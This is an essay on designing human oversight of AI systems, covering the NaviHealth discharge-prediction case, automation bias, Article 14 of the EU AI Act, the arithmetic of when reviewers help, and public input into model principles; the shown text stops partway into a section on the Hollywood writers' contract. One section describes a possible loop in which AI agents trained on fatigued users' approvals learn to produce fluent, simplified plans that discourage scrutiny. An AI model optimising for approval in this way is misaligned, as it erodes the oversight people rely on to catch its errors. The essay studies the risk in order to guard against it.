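# Building human participation into AI systems: boundaries, pauses, memory and protected dissent

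## What it means to build a human role into a system

Companies, hospitals and public agencies use automated systems to recommend or make decisions about people, and many laws and company policies require a person to supervise those systems. This arrangement is usually called a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review, approve or be able to change what the system does. Psychologists who study automation have argued since the 1980s that people in this position often cannot do what others expect of them. Researchers therefore increasingly treat the human role as something to design. They ask what people should decide in advance, when the process has to wait for them, what they must know and practise, and what happens to them if they object.

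A disputed American case illustrates the problem. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages nursing-home care for private Medicare plans. Its software, nH Predict, estimates a patient's discharge date by comparing the patient with six million others in a database. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, describe the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, whose estimated stay was 16.6 days. A NaviHealth medical director cited that estimate in concluding that she no longer qualified. Two days later, on day 17, her insurer, a NaviHealth client, stopped paying, although her medical notes showed that she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge found that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of treatment. NaviHealth told the reporters that the tool is a guide and that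 coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan.

On paper, clinicians decide. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in a lawsuit brought by patients and families, describes about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve care but may not deny it. Only a physician who has reviewed the individual case may do that. The plaintiffs' *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company deliberately limited its employees' discretion by setting a target of keeping stays within 1% of the days that the software projected, and by disciplining or dismissing those who missed it. Futurism, summarising STAT's reporting, put the margin at 3% in 2022 and under 1% a year later. One percent of Walter's 16.6 days is about four hours. The Online Journalism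 Awards' *Denied by AI*, which summarises STAT's series, describes the target as an overall one, so a coordinator could in principle keep one patient longer, but would move away from the target by doing so.

The court has not decided who is right. In February 2026 the parties were still arguing over documents. The remaining claim is a contract claim about whether clinical staff and physicians made the decisions, as the company's plan documents had promised. If the plaintiffs are right about the targets, the coordinators had the power to grant more days but a strong reason not to use it.

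### Terms

"Human in the loop" covers two arrangements, which *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares to a gate and a switch. With a gate, nothing comes out until a person acts, while with a switch, the system runs by itself unless a person stops or alters it. The paper uses "in the loop" only for the gate and calls the switch "on the loop", but much other writing lumps the two together. People can also exert control before the system runs by setting the limits within which it may act. That suits decisions too fast for anyone to correct, such as a car's emergency braking, where a person may still be able to adjust the trigger distance beforehand.

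None of these positions amounts to oversight by itself. For example, someone who must click "approve" on every case, and always does, is necessary to the process but isn't overseeing it.

Participation is structural when software, a rule, a contract or a law fixes the human role, so that the role does not depend on anyone's goodwill or alertness at the time. For example, a payment system can be built so that it cannot release money without a second signature, whereas an instruction to check the output carefully still depends on staff following it.

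Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The out-of-the-loop problem takes longer to appear. A person who has moved from doing a task to watching a machine do it loses track of what is going on and performs badly when they have to step in. Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided after relying on automation for it.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

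*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, gives the classic account of how these problems arise. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of the rest, along with the duty to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that watching and taking over are both harder than they look, and that automation makes them harder.

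An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skill, knowledge and a feel for the current state of the plant. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. This skill fades without use, so after years of watching screens a veteran may have become a beginner again. He discovers this when something has gone wrong and the plant needs more than ordinary skill. His knowledge fades too, since people readily recall only what they often use. He also lacks a feel for the plant's current state. Operators who ran a process by hand might arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get that feel, but an operator who has to take over quickly must act on minimal information.

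People are also poor at monitoring. Vigilance experiments had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where little happens. An alarm therefore has to monitor the system, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

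Even an attentive operator faces what Bainbridge called "an impossible task" in monitoring the computer. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator. It makes decisions too quickly for the operator to check each one, so the operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable. But if human judgement was inadequate for the job, it is unclear whether the operator's assessment is reliable.

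The problem gets worse over time, because the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned the work by hand and their successors will not have. Ironically, the most successful systems, which need human intervention least often, may need the greatest investment in training.

Some of this is specific to industrial control. An insurance reviewer doesn't have to keep a reactor stable and can usually take an hour to think. The arguments about unused knowledge, and about checking a machine that someone chose for its superior judgement, carry over almost unchanged. Bainbridge did not conclude that people should stop automating. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she would let the system shut itself down. In other cases, she suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator.

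### The same argument for AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, such as editing files or operating other software. It argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to both get a task done and supervise the agent. The agent repeatedly asks for permission, and the plans, reasoning and tool settings behind each request arrive faster than anyone can read them. Users begin to approve requests without paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue, and they find shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for instance, treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. Users also do less of the underlying work, so they lose some of the knowledge they need to judge it.

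Bainbridge could not have foreseen that users' approvals may feed back into the machine. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and often evaluate deployed agents by signals such as completed tasks and user disapproval. An alert user who finds a flaw in a plan withholds approval, and the developer learns from that, but a tired user approves the plan because it reads fluently. If the developer counts that approval as a success, further training favours the qualities that won it, such as confident summaries, fewer interruptions and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Such output discourages the next users from looking closely, so their approvals are even weaker evidence that a plan is sound, and training continues on those approvals. This can happen without anyone intending it if developers measure approval when they want correct action that somebody has scrutinised.

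Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility. Parts of it have support, since users prefer and trust models that flatter them, but the paper describes no deployed agent in which anyone has traced the whole loop. The loop also depends on developers' choices. They could, for example, plant known errors in an agent's output and discount approvals from reviewers who miss them. Training on feedback from other AI models instead would also weaken the loop, but developers would give up the human correction that made approvals worth collecting.

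Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise in the middle of a running plan. This is a good explanation of how the tasks differ, but it gives less support for the size of the effect. Part of their evidence for that comes from users' own reports and an early study of brain activity during essay writing.

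### What Article 14 requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. The wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*, as it stood after amendments in July 2026, puts the duty first on providers, the firms that develop a system or place it on the market. They must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to

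- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Before the user of a remote biometric identification system acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it. Lawmakers may waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

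These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometrics and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The Council of the EU's text of the amendment cites delays in preparing the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow.

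Baum and Laux regard Article 14 as an advance on the EU's older data protection law, the GDPR, whose Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". A company might comply with that wording by inserting a person who approves everything, whereas Article 14's phrase "effectively overseen" raises the question of whether the oversight works. People who are aware of automation bias can still be subject to it, and experiments with human reviewers give reason for doubt. Neither Article 14 nor the staffing rule in Article 26 mentions workload or performance targets. Unless regulators interpret "effectively" or "necessary support" to cover them, a care coordinator working to a 1% target could have all five abilities and still send patients home on schedule.

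### Four parts and four questions

Proposals for structural participation therefore cover more than the moment of review, and they have four main parts. Boundaries are limits that people set in advance on what a system may do at all or may do without approval. Pauses stop the process for human judgement at predefined decision thresholds, such as an irreversible action or the appearance of a dangerous capability. Preserved human memory means that people keep the skill to do the work and a usable record of what was decided and why. Protected dissent means that people can object, refuse or report a danger without punishment, and that others have some duty to respond.

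For each part, one can ask whether the person has the authority, information, time and incentive to act. These questions condense a longer list of conditions in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They warn in particular against designs that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

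A human role can fail if the person lacks any one of authority, information, time or incentive. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* recounts that Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in Sacramento, was sure a sepsis alert was wrong because it ignored her patient's leukaemia. She needed a physician's approval to override it and could face discipline if she was mistaken, so she drew the blood. She lacked both the authority and the incentive to act on her judgment. She told Scientific American that another tool at the same hospital, a sensor worn on the chest, flagged changes in vital signs without specifics, so in that case she lacked information. Users of AI agents mostly lack time, and the coordinators at NaviHealth, if the plaintiffs' account holds, lacked incentive.

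### The people around the system

*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that an overseer's authority and information can't be understood by looking at the overseer alone. Drawing on studies of radiology, policing, trading and law, Banks holds that professionals produce their expertise in dealings with other people, so their ability to oversee a system depends on those dealings too. These include relations among the professionals who use the system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect. Banks accepts that interface design matters, but criticizes Article 14 and much of the research for going no further.

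Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, reaches a similar view from the study of workplaces. Management's rules take effect only to the extent that people adopt them in everyday practice. He concludes that good interaction design needs matching organisational design, which he calls "keeping the organization in the loop".

An episode in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* fits the theory. A nurse in Nevada reportedly objected when a sepsis alert triggered urgent fluids for a patient with a dialysis catheter, because they could cause dangerous fluid overload. A physician intervened and ordered a different treatment. Beebe had faced a similar alert with similar confidence. The outcomes differed because the nurse had a colleague with the power to change the order, and it is hard to see how a better screen would explain the difference.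 The relation with affected people matters in the NaviHealth case because patients cannot point out what a prediction missed if they have never heard of it. A lawyer for patients told Ross and Herman that she often found the software's report only after filing a legal complaint, though NaviHealth said that it routinely shared the findings.

Banks's forecasts are less secure than the rest of her theory. She expects AI to make professionals consult one another less, because its output looks certain and agrees with them. She cites a finding that leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, but this finding concerns AI models' replies to their users and doesn't come from observing doctors or judges at work. Adding people also doesn't always increase oversight. When Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring system with two official overseers, they found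 a risk that responsibility would be diffused between the two. They took this as a reason to define the roles more clearly. Their wider scheme separates the person who corrects single decisions from those who look for patterns over days or weeks and those who enforce the rules.

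## When a human reviewer improves the result

Adding a reviewer can make an automated system more accurate or less accurate. Simple arithmetic shows which to expect.

Let *a* be the system's accuracy, meaning the share of cases it gets right. Let *c* be the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. The system gets *a* of the cases right, and the reviewer leaves *a*(1 − *w*) of them alone. It gets the other 1 − *a* wrong, and the reviewer repairs (1 − *a*)*c* of them. Together they reach an accuracy of

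*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

This exceeds *a* only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aw*, so the reviewer has to repair more answers than they spoil.

Take a reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and spoils only 2% of correct answers:

| Accuracy of the system alone | Accuracy after this review | Largest share of correct answers a reviewer with *c* = 0.4 can spoil without doing net harm |
|---|---|---|
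| 80% | 86.4% | 10% |
| 95% | 95.1% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 97.4% | 0.4% |

The reviewer is equally good in all three rows, but when the model is 99% accurate, the reviewer has few errors to find and many correct answers to spoil. For any reviewer, the break-even model accuracy is *c*/(*c* + *w*), which is about 95.2% here. If a company upgrades its model but keeps the same review procedure, reviews that used to improve the results can therefore start making them worse.

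Better models may also change *c* and *w*. The errors that remain may be the most plausible ones, which would lower *c*, and reviewers may lose the skill to spot them, as Mitchell and colleagues warn. But people who trust a system change its answers less often, so *w* may fall too. A reviewer who approves everything has a *c* and a *w* of zero, so employing them adds a salary without changing accuracy.

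One response is to design the review to raise *c*. Another is to review fewer cases. Suppose a system makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, six of them among the 50 cases where it is least certain. Reviewing all 1,000 cases corrects four errors but introduces about 20. Reviewing only the 50 least certain cases corrects two or three errors and introduces about one. Reviewing fewer cases works only if the system's uncertainty reliably indicates where its errors are.

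The formula also counts all errors equally, but a missed blood clot can kill, while a false alarm may lead to unnecessary treatment. When errors differ in harm, one can multiply each side of the comparison by the harm involved. A reviewer who slightly lowers overall accuracy may still be worth having if they catch the worst mistakes.

### How doctors respond to wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians each worked through six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared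 with 90.5% for those who received error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18 percentage points.

These averages allow a rough estimate of *c* and *w*. Physicians with error-free advice still chose a wrong diagnosis in 9.5% of cases, which puts *w* at about 0.095. If the other group did equally well on its three sound recommendations, it was right on about 62% of the flawed ones, which puts *c* at about 0.62. That correction rate is respectable, but such reviewers break even at a system accuracy of only about 87%. They would improve a system that was right 80% of the time and worsen one that was right 95% of the time. The estimate is crude because each group had only 22 people and some may not have consulted the advice. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the advice helped overall.

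*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether reviewers improve as they see how a system's answers turn out, in two experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had supposedly classified as highly or poorly sensitive to a new drug. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

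The labels had no bearing on how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians nevertheless gave it to 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, when the correct answer was 50 for both. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct answer was zero, but the physicians rated it at 67.6 and 47.2.

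A likely reason is that the labels affected what evidence the physicians gathered. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, and so had almost nothing to compare the recoveries with. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial. Doctors normally have a patient's history, and these physicians might have been more suspicious of a classifier described as experimental.

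Doctors can improve on an AI's diagnosis when they can examine the case themselves. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 videos from real colonoscopies, with and without AI advice. Correct advice swayed them more than incorrect advice did, and with AI advice they outperformed both the AI alone and their own unaided diagnoses. They could look at the lesion, whereas the physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* had only a label and a record of recoveries.

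### What the pooled experiments show

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

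Two tasks in one of the pooled studies show the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine, which in the terms used above would mean a higher *c* and a lower *w*.

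Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. By late October 2026, the agents had extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. On average, people and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but trailed whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on the 171 comparisons for which researchers had also tested the AI by itself. Results varied widely between experiments, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular workplace. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those studies may also have differed in other ways.

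Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that such results underrate people because few experiments let them learn. Only ten of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. With that feedback, human–AI combinations tended to do slightly better than the stronger of the two alone, and without it slightly worse, although neither difference was clearly distinct from zero. The gap between feedback and no feedback was larger when the AI also explained its answers. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap.

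This seems to conflict with the result of Vinas and colleagues, whose physicians received feedback after every patient and still did not learn. But that feedback showed them only what happened after the choice they made, not what would have happened otherwise. Reviewers at work often get similarly incomplete feedback. For example, a bank that refuses a loan does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

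### When radiologists override the AI

Over 18 months, radiologists at the American hospital group Northwell Health used an AI tool made by Aidoc to help read 32,501 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that the radiologists disagreed with the tool in 2.2% of cases. Chest specialists reviewed every disagreement and found the radiologist was right in 88.7% of them.

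When there are only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or introduces one, so review raises accuracy whenever more than half of the overrides are right. At Northwell, review produced about 17 more correct answers per 1,000 scans than the tool alone. This mattered because the tool had missed 15% of the confirmed clots. However, the gain required a full reading by a radiologist. The specialists who settled the disagreements were also radiologists and may have shared some of their colleagues' habits.

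*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* gives a less favourable case. Radiologists who were free to use or ignore an AI tool disagreed with it in 144 of 1,143 cases. The AI alone was right in 94.1% of cases and the radiologists in 93.4%, so the radiologists were right in 68 of the disagreements and the AI in 76. The radiologists raised fewer false alarms, but they missed 57 fractures that the AI found and found 37 that it missed. The two tied at 96.5% when results were counted by patient instead of by fracture.

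Human review can improve results more when the reviewer and the AI make different mistakes. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, a study at three centres, the AI made 43 errors, 36 of them false alarms. Radiologists working alone made 29 errors, mostly missed clots, while the AI and radiologists together made seven.

A large gain from review may also just mean that the tool is poor. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the AI's output differed from the radiologists' reports in 546 of 650 examinations, and a specialist sided with the original report in all but two of those. No hospital should use that tool without a radiologist, but it is hard to see what it adds.

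### How an organisation can measure its reviewers

Another employer can infer little about its own staff from Northwell's figures, so it has to take its own measurements. The most direct way to estimate *c* is to put outputs known to be wrong into the normal queue, count how many the reviewers catch, and withdraw the rest before they affect anyone. The employer can estimate *w* from known correct cases in the same queue.

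The planted errors need to resemble the system's real ones, because catching crude mistakes is little evidence that reviewers would catch subtle ones. They should also be rare, because people who meet an error in every other case are likely to be more alert than usual. Precise estimates also require many cases. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. To be reasonably confident that *w* is below 0.4%, an organisation would need about 750 correct cases with none spoiled. That is impractical for most individual reviewers, so the results are more meaningful for a team.

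A second method is to have experts settle real disagreements between the reviewer and the machine, preferably without knowing which answer came from which. According to AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, the Northwell researchers recommended a quality oversight process because the tool was sometimes right when the radiologist disagreed. This method shows whether review helps overall, but it cannot reveal errors that the reviewer and the machine both missed, so an organisation still needs the planted errors to estimate *c*.

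Override rates are easier to collect but much harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in a large hospital system that introduced a tool for detecting lung clots. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, and by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. Some radiologists still rejected half of its positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them.

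The software also logged how often radiologists moved the cursor over its alerts. One group did so for 8% of alerts and another for 45%, but both accepted 81% of its positive findings. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think that the first group was bypassing the tool and the second was examining it closely. A manager who looked only at override rates could not have told the two groups apart.

Review time has a similar weakness, because a fast reviewer isn't necessarily rubber-stamping. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, a radiologist went through 5,289 apparent discrepancies between an AI and the original reports in under five hours, at about three seconds each. Most of the discrepancies were obviously false, and the radiologist still found 47 examinations with clinically relevant findings that the reports had left out. Comparing time with difficulty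 is more informative. A reviewer who spends three seconds on easy cases and several minutes on hard ones is probably reading them, while one who spends twenty seconds on every case may not be.

Any of these measures can become misleading once people have a reason to score well on it. Green (2021) notes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that European and British data protection guidance treats decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. A team could avoid that label by overriding the algorithm more often, with or without good reason. If reviewers reverse a random 5% of the answers from a yes-or-no system that is 95% accurate, accuracy falls to 90.5%. Staff can also leave a case open to make a review look thorough, or warn one another about planted errors.

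Logging reviewers' cursor movements and time per case is also workplace surveillance. A numerical target could distort their judgement, as the target at NaviHealth allegedly did. An organisation can reduce these risks by telling staff that it plants errors, reporting results by team, and looking for faults in the workload or the interface before blaming anyone.

### Whether review shifts the blame

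Green doubts that governments should rely on reviewers at all. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight they require. In London, for example, police judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often departed from risk scores, but commonly to detain people the algorithm had recommended for release.

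His second objection is that oversight policies make flawed systems look safe and shift responsibility from the people who choose them to the people who operate them. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*, after studying several well-known accidents with automated systems. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an outcome they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system, because the nearest human operator absorbs the blame.

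Green's first objection looks too sweeping. The Northwell radiologists reliably corrected the machine, and Green cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many algorithmic errors. His second objection applies even when reviewers do their job well. He argues that if a system needs a great many overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. Even a perfect reviewer could not justify a system that is unjust when it works as intended, and the reviewer's presence might make the system harder to challenge.

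Green would require an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could start. He does not propose letting algorithms run without reviewers. His proposal puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the system, and measurements of *c* and *w* would be the sort of evidence they need.

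### Reasons for review other than accuracy

Palmer (2026), in *The red flag for AI?*, objects to universal review because of its cost. He compares it to the British law of 1865 that required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. For most decisions he prefers testing before deployment, live monitoring, automatic shutdown of a misbehaving system, and checks by a different AI model. The arithmetic supports him when a system is very accurate and its errors are easy to reverse. But he thinks decisions that seriously affect an individual should involve a human "who can hear the person and change the outcome".

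Accuracy is not the only reason for that exception. Officials often have to weigh conflicting aims in circumstances that no rule was written for, and Green argues that people are entitled to a decision that responds to their own situation. People also need to know about a decision and be able to contest it. Palmer quotes the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities, as saying that oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if people can seek redress only after a decision has affected them. Frances Walter, the NaviHealth patient, did not win her case until long after her insurer had stopped paying.

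Listening to the people affected by a decision can also make it more accurate. A patient can tell a reviewer that she lives alone or cannot dress herself, information the software may not have. A reviewer who learns this from her is much better placed to find an error than one who only re-reads the software's score. Reviewers who work through a queue without hearing from the people affected deny them a say, even if the final decisions are accurate.

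There is little evidence on how well review serves these other aims. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a survey of 140 studies, found that researchers often discussed accountability but rarely tested it. Accountability does not have to fall on the reviewer. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, Singapore's financial regulator has proposed guidelines that would make boards and senior managers answerable for AI decisions in lending, risk and fraud. They have the power to replace a bad model or give reviewers more time.

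## Who decides what an AI system may not do

The developer or employer usually decides what an AI system is for and what it may never do. Workers, patients and the public sometimes have a say too, but their influence varies widely. A reviewer works within limits that others have already set. A care coordinator who can approve extra days of treatment, for instance, still has to use whatever prediction tool the company has bought.

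People who are consulted give an opinion, and those in charge decide what to do with it. When two sides decide jointly, neither can go ahead until they agree or a neutral third party settles the matter. A veto lets one side stop a proposal alone, but not replace it.

These distinctions go back to Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), about American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes that were supposed to involve residents. Her ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to educate or "cure" residents instead of listening to them. Arnstein called the next three rungs (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because residents may be heard but officials still judge whether their advice is legitimate or feasible. Residents gain real power only with partnership, in which they negotiate decisions with officials. They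 gain more with delegated power, which can include a veto, and with citizen control. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) applies her criticism to AI companies, which usually choose both the questions they put to the public and the answers they accept.

The ladder ranks power and not results. A consultation that a company takes seriously may change more than a veto that nobody uses.

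### Participatory design

Participatory design began close to the partnership rung. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces it to projects that researchers and Scandinavian trade unions ran in the 1970s, when workers feared that computers would replace or deskill them. The designers learned how people did the work, the workers learned what the technology could do, and together they developed alternatives. These workers had strong unions behind them, but patients or welfare claimants invited to design workshops today usually don't.

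Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, examined 80 research papers on participatory AI projects and interviewed 12 of the researchers involved. They recorded what the participants could influence:

| Decision open to participants | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| The user interface, such as how the system explains its output | 80 |
| The system's purpose and scope | 8 |
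| The model itself, including its inputs, its objective or its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Whether to use AI at all | 0 |

Most projects consulted people on details after somebody else had made the main decisions. In 74 projects, the project leads chose the participants. Only 18 went back to the same people more than once. An interviewee from industry admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time.

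The zero in the table partly results from how the researchers chose their sample. They looked for papers about designing AI systems, and a project whose participants talked the organisers out of using AI would probably not have produced one. But the interviewees also said discussions often covered how an organisation would deploy AI and not whether it should.

Usually only the organisers' own promises bind them to act on what participants tell them. Participants can still achieve a lot when they do the work themselves. Elmqvist and colleagues cite a project in which contributors without formal training helped build translation systems for more than 30 African languages. They doubt that any community could take part in training the largest general-purpose models in this way, since training one can cost over a billion dollars. They see more room for participation when an organisation adapts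 such a model to a particular workplace or community.

### Public input into a model's principles

The public can comment on the written principles that developers use to shape large models. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and during training its models criticise and revise their own answers according to its principles. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, was attracted to written principles because it saw them as a direct way to steer a model.

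In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, to help choose a chatbot's rules. Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The researchers then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) found that the model trained on the public's principles was less biased on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on other tasks.

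According to the newsletter Ben's Bites, the public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped by about half, and the public's emphasised encouraging good behaviour more than avoiding bad behaviour. The organisers left out some of the public's statements because they lacked consensus or seemed problematic. Anthropic was free to ignore the result. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said the research had led it to add one principle, on respect for disability rights, to its own constitution.

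OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise for the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several sensitive prompts and explained their choices. They did not review the Spec itself. A language model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI had already trained that model on data about human preferences, which may explain some of the agreement and makes the result weaker evidence of public support for the Spec.

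Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of them into proposed changes to the Spec. Its internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others and set the rest aside. The company did not check the final proposals with the participants. It also said it was less likely to accept changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the firmest limits.

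In January 2026, OpenAI published a dataset based on the same participants' views. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes about 15,000 criteria for good and bad answers to 986 prompts, many of them written by participants. The criteria often conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user wants it, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt, which makes it easier to use but favours the group's dominant views.

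None of this has given the public a vote. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version after considering public feedback among other inputs. This still counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, although outsiders can now use the published data to check some of the company's choices.

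### German works councils

German works councils have much stronger rights over a narrower subject. Employees elect the council, and section 87 of the Works Constitution Act requires an employer to get the council's agreement before introducing technology intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long applied this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it covers a lot of ordinary software that logs what each user does.

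If the employer and the council cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. Each side appoints the same number of members, and a neutral person chairs it. The committee can approve a system over the council's objections, so the council shares the decision but does not have an absolute veto. The employer can't go ahead without the council's agreement or a ruling from the committee, and if it tries, the council can ask a labour court to stop it.

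The outcome is usually a works agreement that binds the employer. It can specify what data a system records, who may see them, and whether managers may use them to discipline anyone. Since 2021 the law has treated an outside expert as necessary when a council has to assess AI, and the employer pays the expert. Unlike most participants in design workshops, council members have both authority and access to technical advice.

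A Hamburg case shows how narrow the right is. An employer allowed staff to use ChatGPT through their own accounts, and the works council tried to stop this. The city's labour court rejected the council's application in January 2024, partly because the employer could not see what employees did in those accounts. The monitoring rule protects employees from surveillance, so it does not cover a tool that is inaccurate or unfair but monitors no employees. A German council could probably have bargained over software that measured each care coordinator against a target like the one alleged at NaviHealth, but patients would have had no say in that bargaining.

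### The Hollywood writers' contract

American screenwriters won limits on AI after a strike in 2023. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, their union, the Writers Guild of America, had demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts, not serve as source material, and not be trained on members' work.

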